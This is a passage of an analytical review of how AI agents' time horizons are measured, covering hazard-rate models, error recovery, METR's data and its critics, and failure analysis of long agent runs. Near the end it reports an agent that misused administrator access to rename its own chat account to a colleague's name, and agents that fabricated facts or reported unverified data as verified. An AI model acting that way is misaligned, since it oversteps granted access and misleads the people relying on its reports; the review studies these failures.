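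An agent's hazard rate can appear to fall with task length even if it stays constant within every run. Suppose a test suite contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. The agent has a constant hazard rate on both kinds, with a half-life of four hours on the easy tasks and 15 minutes on the hard ones. Its average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks, 30% on three-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. If we treat these averages as the progress of a single run, the agent seems to have a 55% chance of failing in the first hour and, if it gets that far, 21% in the second and 16% in each of the next two. The apparent hazard falls because the agent fails almost all the hard tasks that take two hours or more, so nearly all its successes at those lengths are on easy tasks.

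Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original essay. For METR's formula with β = 1, which is roughly the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the mixture can be written down exactly. Let every task have its own constant hazard rate λ, and let the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h across tasks. The average success rate at length t is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

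which is METR's curve. Zhao proves the general result. Every curve of METR's form with β at or below 1 is a mixture of constant hazard rates, and so is every Weibull curve with κ at or below 1. The same curves are also compatible with a hazard rate that rises during each task, provided that tasks differ enough from one another. When Zhao simulated agents with constant hazard rates on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit returned a κ of 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's estimates for real models.

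Ord's concession therefore went further than the fits justify. The fits show that success falls more slowly with task length than a single half-life predicts, but differences between tasks could entirely explain this. Better data would help only if it included something besides one success rate per length. Zhao examined how well repeated runs of the same task agree in METR's data, and found no evidence that hazard rates decline within a task. There were signs that hazard rates rise for some of the stronger models, but that result assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task.

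### Why the curves cannot count decisions

Suppose that a task contains d decisions per minute of human time, and that the agent gets each one fatally wrong with probability q. A task of t minutes then has dt decisions, and

$$S(t) = (1-q)^{dt}, \qquad H = \frac{\ln 2}{-d\,\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{0.69}{dq}$$

The data determine H, which depends only on the product of two unknowns, failures per decision and decisions per human minute. A half-life of 60 minutes fits an agent that faces one decision a minute and fails 1.15% of them as well as it fits an agent that faces one decision every ten minutes and fails 10.9%. The first agent has a 50% chance of getting through 60 decisions without failing, and the second has the same chance of getting through six. Their success rates are identical at every task length, so testing them on tasks of different human lengths can't distinguish them. Replacing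 the half-life model with a Weibull curve doesn't help, because κ describes the shape of the decline and the same product still sets its scale.

The two agents' success rates would differ on tasks whose decisions someone had counted. An agent with a 60-minute half-life should complete the four-hour database migration 6% of the time and the six-hour port 1.6% of the time. An agent that fails only at consequential decisions, and fails 10.9% of them, should complete the migration, which has five, 56% of the time and the port, which has two, 79% of the time.

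The same ambiguity affects growth in the horizon. Suppose an agent's horizon rises from one hour to four. Its failure rate per decision may have fallen to a quarter, in which case it can now get about four times as many decisions right in a row. Or its failure rate may be unchanged while it faces a quarter as many decisions per human hour, perhaps because it already knows things that an earlier model had to work out. In that case, it can't get any more decisions right in a row than before. A combination of the two could also produce the same rise.

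### Adding recovery

So far every error has been fatal. Dziri and colleagues allowed for recovery in one of their results, but only by luck, as when a second mistake happens to cancel the first. If an agent on the right track makes an error with probability ε at each step, and an agent on the wrong track returns with probability c, the chance of being right after n steps follows

$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

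and settles at c/(c + ε) instead of falling to zero. With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of a lucky return, it settles at 9%. Dziri and colleagues reasonably assumed that luck is rare in multiplication. But an agent that runs tests and reads error messages has more than luck to rely on, and if it returns with a probability of 20% at each step, it ends up right about 95% of the time however long the task is.

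That is too generous, since some errors become permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. An error contaminates a clean run. At each later step, the agent repairs the damage with probability r, the run fails with probability b, or nothing changes. An error is therefore eventually fatal with probability b/(b + r). The paper's illustration sets b at 5%. At that value, every error is eventually fatal if the agent never repairs anything, one in five if r is 20%, and one in ten if r is 45%.

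Recovery adds another unknown to the product. The curves now identify only decisions per minute, multiplied by errors per decision, multiplied by the share of errors that the agent never repairs. For the 60-minute half-life, the error rates that fit are:

| Share of errors repaired | Error rate at one decision a minute | Error rate at one every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15% | 10.9% |
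| Half | 2.3% | 21.8% |
| Four in five | 5.7% | 54.6% |

An agent that errs on more than half of its decisions and repairs most of the damage thus has the same time horizon as one that faces ten times as many decisions, errs on about 1% of them and repairs nothing. If an agent learned to repair nine errors in ten instead of eight, its half-life would double without any improvement in its first choices. Constant rates of error, repair and failure also produce a roughly exponential decline over long tasks, so the exponential fit is not strong evidence that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, though Ord had taken it as indirect evidence of this.

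Studies that observe errors directly support Ord's suspicion better than the curve does. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model labeled the errors that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made in long conversations with tool use. Qwen3-8B later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task. Partial recovery may help little. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), which covers 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably account for part of that gap, since they make both recovery and completion less likely.

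Errors also cluster. In the software tasks of *Locating Hidden Failures*, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If errors were independent, an agent would have about a 9% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. With clustering, the chance is about 22%. A per-step error rate averaged over many runs can therefore make the first error seem to come sooner than it does.

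Some of this clustering may come from hard tasks, on which most steps go wrong. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis that compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the step formula with 23,392 runs by ten models and concluded that success falls faster than the formula predicts. That is true of some models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. A fixed failure rate per step can't produce this leveling off unless the agent recovers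 or the longer tasks are easier per step.

### Counting steps directly

Researchers can avoid having to guess the number of decisions by building tasks with a known number of steps. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) does this in part. It measures the length of 120 tasks by the number of actions in the best available solution, and finds that success is 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest. But the tasks vary, so the longer ones may also be harder in other ways. Sinha and colleagues instead made every step the same.

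Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the necessary knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry it out. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

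All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record less than half the time. A constant failure rate of about 4.5% per turn would give that result, but the actual rate rose as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns and controlled how many of its answers were wrong. Even when the whole record was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when the record contains its earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length but still showed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show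 self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. Another test gave the models many words at once and measured the most words each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that answered without reasoning managed six at most, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the step formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. A person taking ten seconds per word would need about six hours for the same sum, but an agent with access to a programming language could do it in a single coarse step.

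Zhao ran a similar test in November 2026 and found that a step's failure rate depends on the length of the task around it. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, attempted 100 chains of these steps, eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. A failure rate measured on short tasks may therefore underestimate how often the same steps fail in a long one.

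Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took advantage of this by making every step a separate task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, language models could solve the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, which is at most 63 moves.

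Their system, MAKER, called a language model separately for each move. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning was more often confused in those.

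If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the correct answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With one wrong vote in a thousand and k = 3, the winning answer is wrong about once in a billion steps. The chance of finishing the puzzle is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle needs only a few more votes per move. In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

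Voting helps only if the wrong answers are fairly independent. In MAKER, errors occurred on some moves far more often than chance would predict, and discarding suspicious answers removed many of them. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped a mid-sized model only slightly. This may be because their model was given the whole record, so the same earlier mistakes influenced every vote, while each MAKER call was given only the current position. Voting is also harder when steps are large. MAKER counts only exact matches as votes for the same answer, and although samples of a single move often match, samples of a 300-line program almost never do. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

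Both experiments show that a language model can complete very long chains of steps, and that the length depends heavily on the setup around the model. But the steps in these chains are opportunities for error. Every sum and every move has to be right, and each depends on the one before, so a mechanical count would give the puzzle a decision depth of more than a million. Yet the model never has to decide how to solve the puzzle, because the prompt contains the strategy, just as it contained the sequence of words in Sinha and colleagues' test. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish execution from what they call insights, meaning ideas, plans and strategies. They report only preliminary experiments in which agents multiplying large numbers also vote on how to divide up the problem.

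Voting amplifies the answer the model already favors, so it works only if the correct answer is the most common one. That is a safe assumption when a rule determines the next move, but not when the model has to choose a plan. In the database migration, the model might choose the bad rule of matching customers by email address in six samples out of ten. If the other four all contain the right rule, a single sample is right 40% of the time, and voting until one answer leads by three lowers that to 23%.

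## How well does human time predict which tasks agents fail?

Across METR's tasks, which take humans from about a second to about 30 hours, human time predicts fairly well which ones agents fail. Within narrower ranges it predicts much less, and for some kinds of work outside software it predicts almost nothing. A task's decision depth could explain part of this pattern, but so could agents' missing knowledge, their trouble reading a computer screen, or how researchers set up the test.

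### Converting human time into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Their simpler fit replaces the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of several pieces that join smoothly. Their fuller fit uses item-response theory, a set of methods for scoring exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. For system j and task i it takes the form

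$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The system's ability is α, the task's difficulty is θ, and the task's human time is T. The function f converts human time into difficulty. The rest of the difficulty is split between ξ, which is shared by a family of related tasks (METR has 79 families), and ε, which is specific to each task.

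The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold rises. Both fits predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's formula did on all 12 measures.

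The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk of failure per minute of human work. Under that assumption, an agent with a 15-minute half-life should complete 91% of two-minute tasks and 25% of 30-minute tasks. Either the number of consequential decisions barely grows over that range, or each decision is harder in the shorter tasks.

The correction mostly changes how to read past progress. The corrected horizons differ most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the generation of GPT-4, and the three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line. Another range where difficulty barely rises with task length would make horizons grow quickly without much gain in ability, and a range where it rises steeply would make progress seem to stall.

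They also found that their ability scores α, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's number may therefore be closer to a general score on the test suite, expressed in minutes, than to a measurement of task length. This is consistent with treating human time as a scale of difficulty, but it doesn't support treating it as a count of decisions.

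### When repeated runs agree

If task length alone determined the chance of success, and METR's repeated runs were independent, one system's runs on one task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. That figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all had the same outcome 83% of the time, so the all-or-nothing pattern in GPT-5's results near its horizon is common.

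Agents could fail step by step and still produce this agreement, if the chains of risky decisions differ between tasks. The agreement therefore doesn't show that each task is simply within or beyond a system's reach.

In an invented example, two tasks each take a human one hour, and any wrong decision causes the agent to fail. The first task has 5 decisions, and the agent gets each wrong 1% of the time. The second has 100 decisions, and the agent gets each wrong 5% of the time. The agent completes the first task 95% of the time and the second 0.6% of the time. Six runs of the same task all succeed or all fail 74% of the time on the first task and 97% of the time on the second, or about 85% on average. Someone who knew only that both tasks take an hour, and so applied the average success rate of 48% to each, would expect six runs to agree about 3% of the time.

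The agreement between runs is evidence against the assumption that an hour of work carries the same risk of failure in every task. It provides little evidence about where in a task agents fail.

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not fully predict which tasks a system fails. Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for runs of the same system on the same task being more alike than the system's ability and the task's difficulty could explain. Some tasks must be easy for one system and hard for another of equal overall ability. One system may know a published attack that the other doesn't. Or a system may make the same bad choice every time, such as matching the shop's customers by email address, in which case six runs contain only one independent mistake.

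### A much flatter curve for office work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a flatter curve than METR's across a broad range of jobs. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and kept those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote specific examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. Workers with at least six months in the occupation estimated how long each example would take a person and rated five models' answers to it from 1 to 9, without being told that the answers came from AI. The final data contain 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

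A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of answers reached that level. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase.

METR's slope is even steeper for a single system. The figure of 1.08 appears to pool systems of very different ability, which flattens the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope in METR's formula was about 1 per unit of natural logarithm, or 2.3 per tenfold increase. Here is what each slope implies for a task ten times as long as one with a 60% success rate:

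| Data | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase | Success on the longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational tasks, all models | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's tasks, systems pooled | −1.08 | 34% |
| METR's tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.3 | 13% |

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each model, and even the steepest curves were much flatter than METR's, so pooling the models doesn't explain the flat slope for office work.

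They conclude that the steepness of the curve affects how automation spreads. If the curve is steep, a better model goes from failing to succeeding on a narrow band of task lengths, so automation suddenly affects one group of workers at a time. If the curve is flat, a better model succeeds a little more often at every length. In their data, newer models did improve by about the same amount in log-odds on short and long tasks.

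A flat curve also makes the time horizon a poor summary of progress, because a small rise in success rates greatly increases the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In this study, the task length that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or grew about 22-fold a year, compared with the seven-month doubling time that METR originally reported. Over the same period, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

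### Can the slope count dependent steps?

Mertens and colleagues also show how the slope could, in principle, carry information about something close to decision depth. Their estimates don't depend on this derivation, but it is the most explicit link anyone has proposed between the two.

Suppose a task requires N critical actions in sequence, and one fatal error among them makes the result unacceptable. The number of actions may grow faster or slower than human time T:

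$$N = N_0\,T^{\gamma}$$

If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many critical actions. If γ is 0.5, it has about three times as many, and if γ is 0, it has the same number.

On each attempt, the model gets through some number B of critical actions before its first fatal error. Mertens and colleagues assume that log₁₀ B follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with center μ and spread σ. The attempt succeeds if B is at least N, so the chance of success is

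$$P = \Lambda\!\left(\frac{\mu - \log_{10} N_0}{\sigma} - \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,\log_{10} T\right), \qquad \Lambda(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the curve they fitted, and its slope is −γ/σ. Because the data give only this ratio, a flat slope could mean either that longer tasks have few extra dependent steps (a small γ) or that the length of chain a model can sustain varies widely from one attempt to the next (a large σ).

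If failure works as the derivation supposes, the number of critical actions in the occupational tasks almost certainly grows more slowly than human time. If it grew in proportion, a slope of −0.27 would require a σ of 3.7. A quarter of attempts would then last more than 10,000 times as long as the median attempt, and another quarter less than a ten-thousandth as long, which is implausible. With METR's pooled slope, the factor would be only about 10.

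Any estimate of how much more slowly critical actions increase with task length is guesswork. If σ is the same in both studies and γ is 1 for METR's tasks, then γ is 0.25 for the occupational tasks, and a task ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many critical actions. But the study's results suggest that σ varies. On tasks from the same pool, models with more than 100 billion parameters had a slope of −0.32, and smaller models had a slope of −0.23. The tasks' γ can't depend on which model attempts them, so the difference must come from the models. Mertens and colleagues interpret the differences between occupations as differences in γ, which is justified only if σ is the same across occupations.

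Their other version of the derivation removes σ. If fatal errors arrive at a constant rate along the chain, success follows a Weibull curve, and its shape parameter κ replaces the slope. Their fitted success rates, about 67% for a 15-minute task and 53% for a 40-hour one, correspond to a κ of about 0.09. Hamilton's estimates for agents on METR's tasks were between 0.6 and 0.9. Taken literally, a κ of 0.09 means that a task ten times as long has only about 1.2 times as many critical actions. But Zhao showed that differences between tasks also lower κ, so this version replaces the unknown σ with another unknown, the size of that effect.

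### What a week of work becomes in a 700-word answer

In half of the 22 groups of occupations that Mertens and colleagues studied, including legal work, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the derivation, this would mean that a ten-hour legal task has no more dependent steps than a one-hour task. That could easily be true of the legal tasks in the survey, but it is hard to believe of the work done in a law firm.

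Each example was a scenario of about 150 words that contained all the information needed. The model wrote one answer of at most 700 words, without files, tools or anyone to consult. In one example that a worker rated as a week's work, a training specialist must design a nine-month program for future leaders at a manufacturing firm with two sites, three shifts and a union. A person might spend much of that week talking to supervisors and revising the plan after the union objects, but the model only has to describe a plausible program.

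In a five-minute example at the other end of the scale, a waiter splits a restaurant bill into three checks. Food and alcohol have different tax rates, one dish is free, and the appetizers are half price. One model charged each of two groups $6 for half a plate of calamari, although the whole plate cost $6 after the discount. A bill like this has one right total, unlike a leadership program, which could satisfy a manager in many different forms.

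Between these two examples, human time rises almost 500-fold while the number of agent steps stays at one. The length of the answer hardly changes, and there may even be fewer decisions that can spoil it. The flat slope is therefore good evidence that human time can increase without an increase in decision depth, at least when a task is reduced to a written answer, but it is not evidence that the same models could carry out a week of work in which each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

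The word limit was probably a minor factor, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words. If it hurt answers to the longest tasks, it would have made the curve steeper. Subject matter doesn't seem to be the main reason for the flatter curve either. Computer and mathematical occupations are the most like METR's tasks, yet their slope was −0.29, close to the overall figure. Mertens and colleagues think the difference may arise because METR's tasks have more definite answers. Their own tasks involved no interaction with an environment, which seems at least as important.

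Errors in the time estimates would flatten the slope too, because they mix long tasks with short ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. By comparison, Alexander Barry found in an analysis published by METR (2026) that 80% of METR's expert estimates were within a factor of about four of the tasks' true lengths. But METR's experts were estimating tasks that people could sit down and do, whereas a worker in the survey may have been thinking of the real leadership program rather than a two-page description.

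### Screens, videos and freelance jobs

METR has also found that horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied its method to other benchmarks. According to Kwa's summary (METR, 2026), horizons for math were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes when working from images of a screen.

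Kwa attributes much of that gap to poor perception. An agent can fail at something that adds almost no time for a person and no consequential decisions for the agent, as with the drifting pop-up window in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

Human time can predict AI success well within a field even if the time horizon there is shorter than in other fields. For questions about videos, however, Nguyen and Fithian note that human time and AI success were only weakly correlated, and that METR itself questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure for such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may also need some annotation other than human time.

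SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs with the prices clients paid for them, is an exception within software work. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, according to METR's January note. Kwa admits in the note that the lack of correlation is unexplained: "I still don't know why this is."

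Price may be a worse stand-in for human time than Kwa assumes, since it may also reflect how urgent a job was or how few freelancers wanted it. SWE-Lancer would then be weak evidence about human time. Alternatively, expensive jobs may take longer for reasons that don't make them harder for a model, such as the time a newcomer needs to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Timing people on the same jobs would show which explanation is right.

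### Is difficulty a matter of time at all?

Critics of METR's measure disagree about how much is wrong with it. In *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Adam Scholl (2025) objects to the concept itself. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but Scholl doubts that Amundsen's achievement was in any useful sense three-fifths as hard. Some tasks are hard because they need a new idea, others because they need persuasion or sheer labor, and Scholl sees no reason to expect that hours can put them all on one scale.

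Scholl also argues that METR's tasks are unusual because they have precise success criteria that a computer can check. Developers can train models directly on such problems, so progress on them might be weak evidence of how models would do on problems where nobody yet knows what a solution would look like.

One of the METR study's authors replied in the comments that the study had tested how well its results carry over to more realistic work. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation was new, a resource was limited, or the work required real-time coordination. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone predicted, but their success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of these tasks as on the cleaner half.

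The reply fairly defends the trend within the suite, but it does little to address Scholl's concern, because the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The reply also confirms that length leaves out something that affects how agents perform. Several kinds of messiness plausibly add consequential decisions, since an agent with a limited budget or a moving deadline has more choices it can get wrong.

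### Few tasks and familiar topics

Shashwat Goel (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, accepts that task length is worth measuring but thinks people infer far too much from METR's chart. During 2025, the best models' horizons moved through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Many of these tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, and their topics were public. A developer that trained its models on those subjects for commercial reasons would raise their horizons without trying to.

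A gap in a model's skills can look like a limit on the length of task it can complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly in cybersecurity. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking because it could be misused. If so, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflects a missing skill, and the number of decisions in the longer tasks had little to do with its failures on them.

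Goel's other complaint is that the horizon may add little to a plain success rate. Goel reproduced METR's exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths. Which tasks a model passed made almost no difference to the trend. This is consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's later finding that METR's horizons closely match their own ability scores.

A METR employee, speaking personally, answered that the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because many other curves give the same result. Another commenter tested Goel's suspicion that the link between length and success came mostly from tasks that take people a few seconds. Without those tasks, the average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, nearly the same as the 7.2 points with them. But human time then accounted for only 51% of the variation in success, down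 from 83%. Human time thus remains a useful predictor for tasks of a minute or more, though a weaker one.

METR has since tested the effect of public tasks, which make up about 15% of its current suite. In its March analysis, leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of that drop came from removing a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The drop still illustrates Goel's point that a horizon estimate can depend heavily on a handful of tasks.

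### Who held the stopwatch

Nathan Witkin rejects METR's chart altogether. Much of Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) concerns the people whose working times define the scale. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. The times for the 97 tasks that supply most of the original chart's range come from 286 successful attempts, about three per task. METR paid people by the hour in addition to the bonuses, and Witkin argues that this let most of them earn more by working slowly.

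Witkin also cites METR's review of recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, those people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of a ten-minute task is reading, its human time is a poor guide to how much there is to get wrong. This overhead could account for part of Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, which covers the same task lengths.

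METR gave no comment before the essay appeared, but its January note covers several of the same issues. Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and that different timing conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Kwa maintains that the growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If every time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change.

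Witkin replies that the errors are probably not the same at every length. Experts might save little time on a one-minute task and a lot on an eight-hour one, in which case correcting the times would compress the scale. If the gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers widened steadily from 5-fold on the shortest tasks to 18-fold on the longest, correcting for it would shrink a 10,000-fold range of task lengths by a factor of 3.6, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eight.

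Witkin's objection thus has a limited effect on the trend since 2019. It could matter more for recent growth, which covers a much narrower range. If the whole factor of 3.6 fell between one hour and 12 hours, it would remove about half of the doublings in between. Kwa concedes a version of this point, saying that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times.

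Witkin told readers of Transformer, which published the essay, that the chart should not change anyone's views, except to confirm that AI is improving at software engineering. Witkin thought METR's comparison across domains didn't help because the other benchmarks also relied on guessed times and developers were training hard for all of them. Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because a success rate that falls steadily over a 10,000-fold range of human time is not noise, even though correlated errors weaken the evidence.

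### Uncertain horizons and a steadier trend

Time horizon estimates for the strongest models are now very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guessed than measured.

The shape of the fitted curve adds further uncertainty. In METR's March analysis, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower and moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Noise in the human times also inflates horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many that people overestimated, and Barry thinks correcting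 for this might lower the best horizons by around 30%, though anything from no change to 60% is possible. He still considers the choice of tasks, and the fact that human time is "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models", to be larger sources of uncertainty than any of these statistical choices.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss found that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's data about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

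The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler carries the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, whereas METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the guessed times, the confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could be anything from about two hours to more than eleven. Doubling times still moved by less than 10%.

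The doubling time could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. The long tasks would then seem shorter than they would be for the people who timed the short ones, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. Witkin is concerned that the people who timed long tasks may have lacked expertise, which would make those tasks seem longer and mean that horizons grew more slowly than the chart shows.

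## Where in a long run is the outcome decided?

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead of searching the staff directory, the agent used its administrator access to the chat to change the name of its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

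*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which uses this run as its main example, counts 98 actions but only two changes to the outside world: the new account name and the misdirected message. Those two changes decided the outcome. The agent twice received information that showed its mistake and did nothing about it.

The run comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of 175 office tasks on which the most successful agent averaged about 27 steps. The paper describes a very similar case, in which an agent couldn't find the right person and renamed another user instead. It gives this as an example of the fake shortcuts agents sometimes invent when they don't know what to do next.

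### Faults in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs to see how typical such a run is. The renamed-account run is not among them. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task, and 88 of them involved answering research questions. In each run, the annotator looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and for the symptom, meaning the step where the system gave the wrong answer or the run ended.

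In the question-answering runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. The gap adds little information beyond the fault's position, because a symptom is defined as appearing at or near the end. Many of the runs were also short. One of the two question-answering systems typically took about nine steps, so a fault 18% of the way through came around the second step.

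In 42% of the faults, the largest group, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as stating a fact that the agent had never looked up.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already in the record when the error first occurred.

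An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. This result is weak evidence of how often agents repair their mistakes, because a run with a full repair would probably have succeeded and so wouldn't be in the sample.

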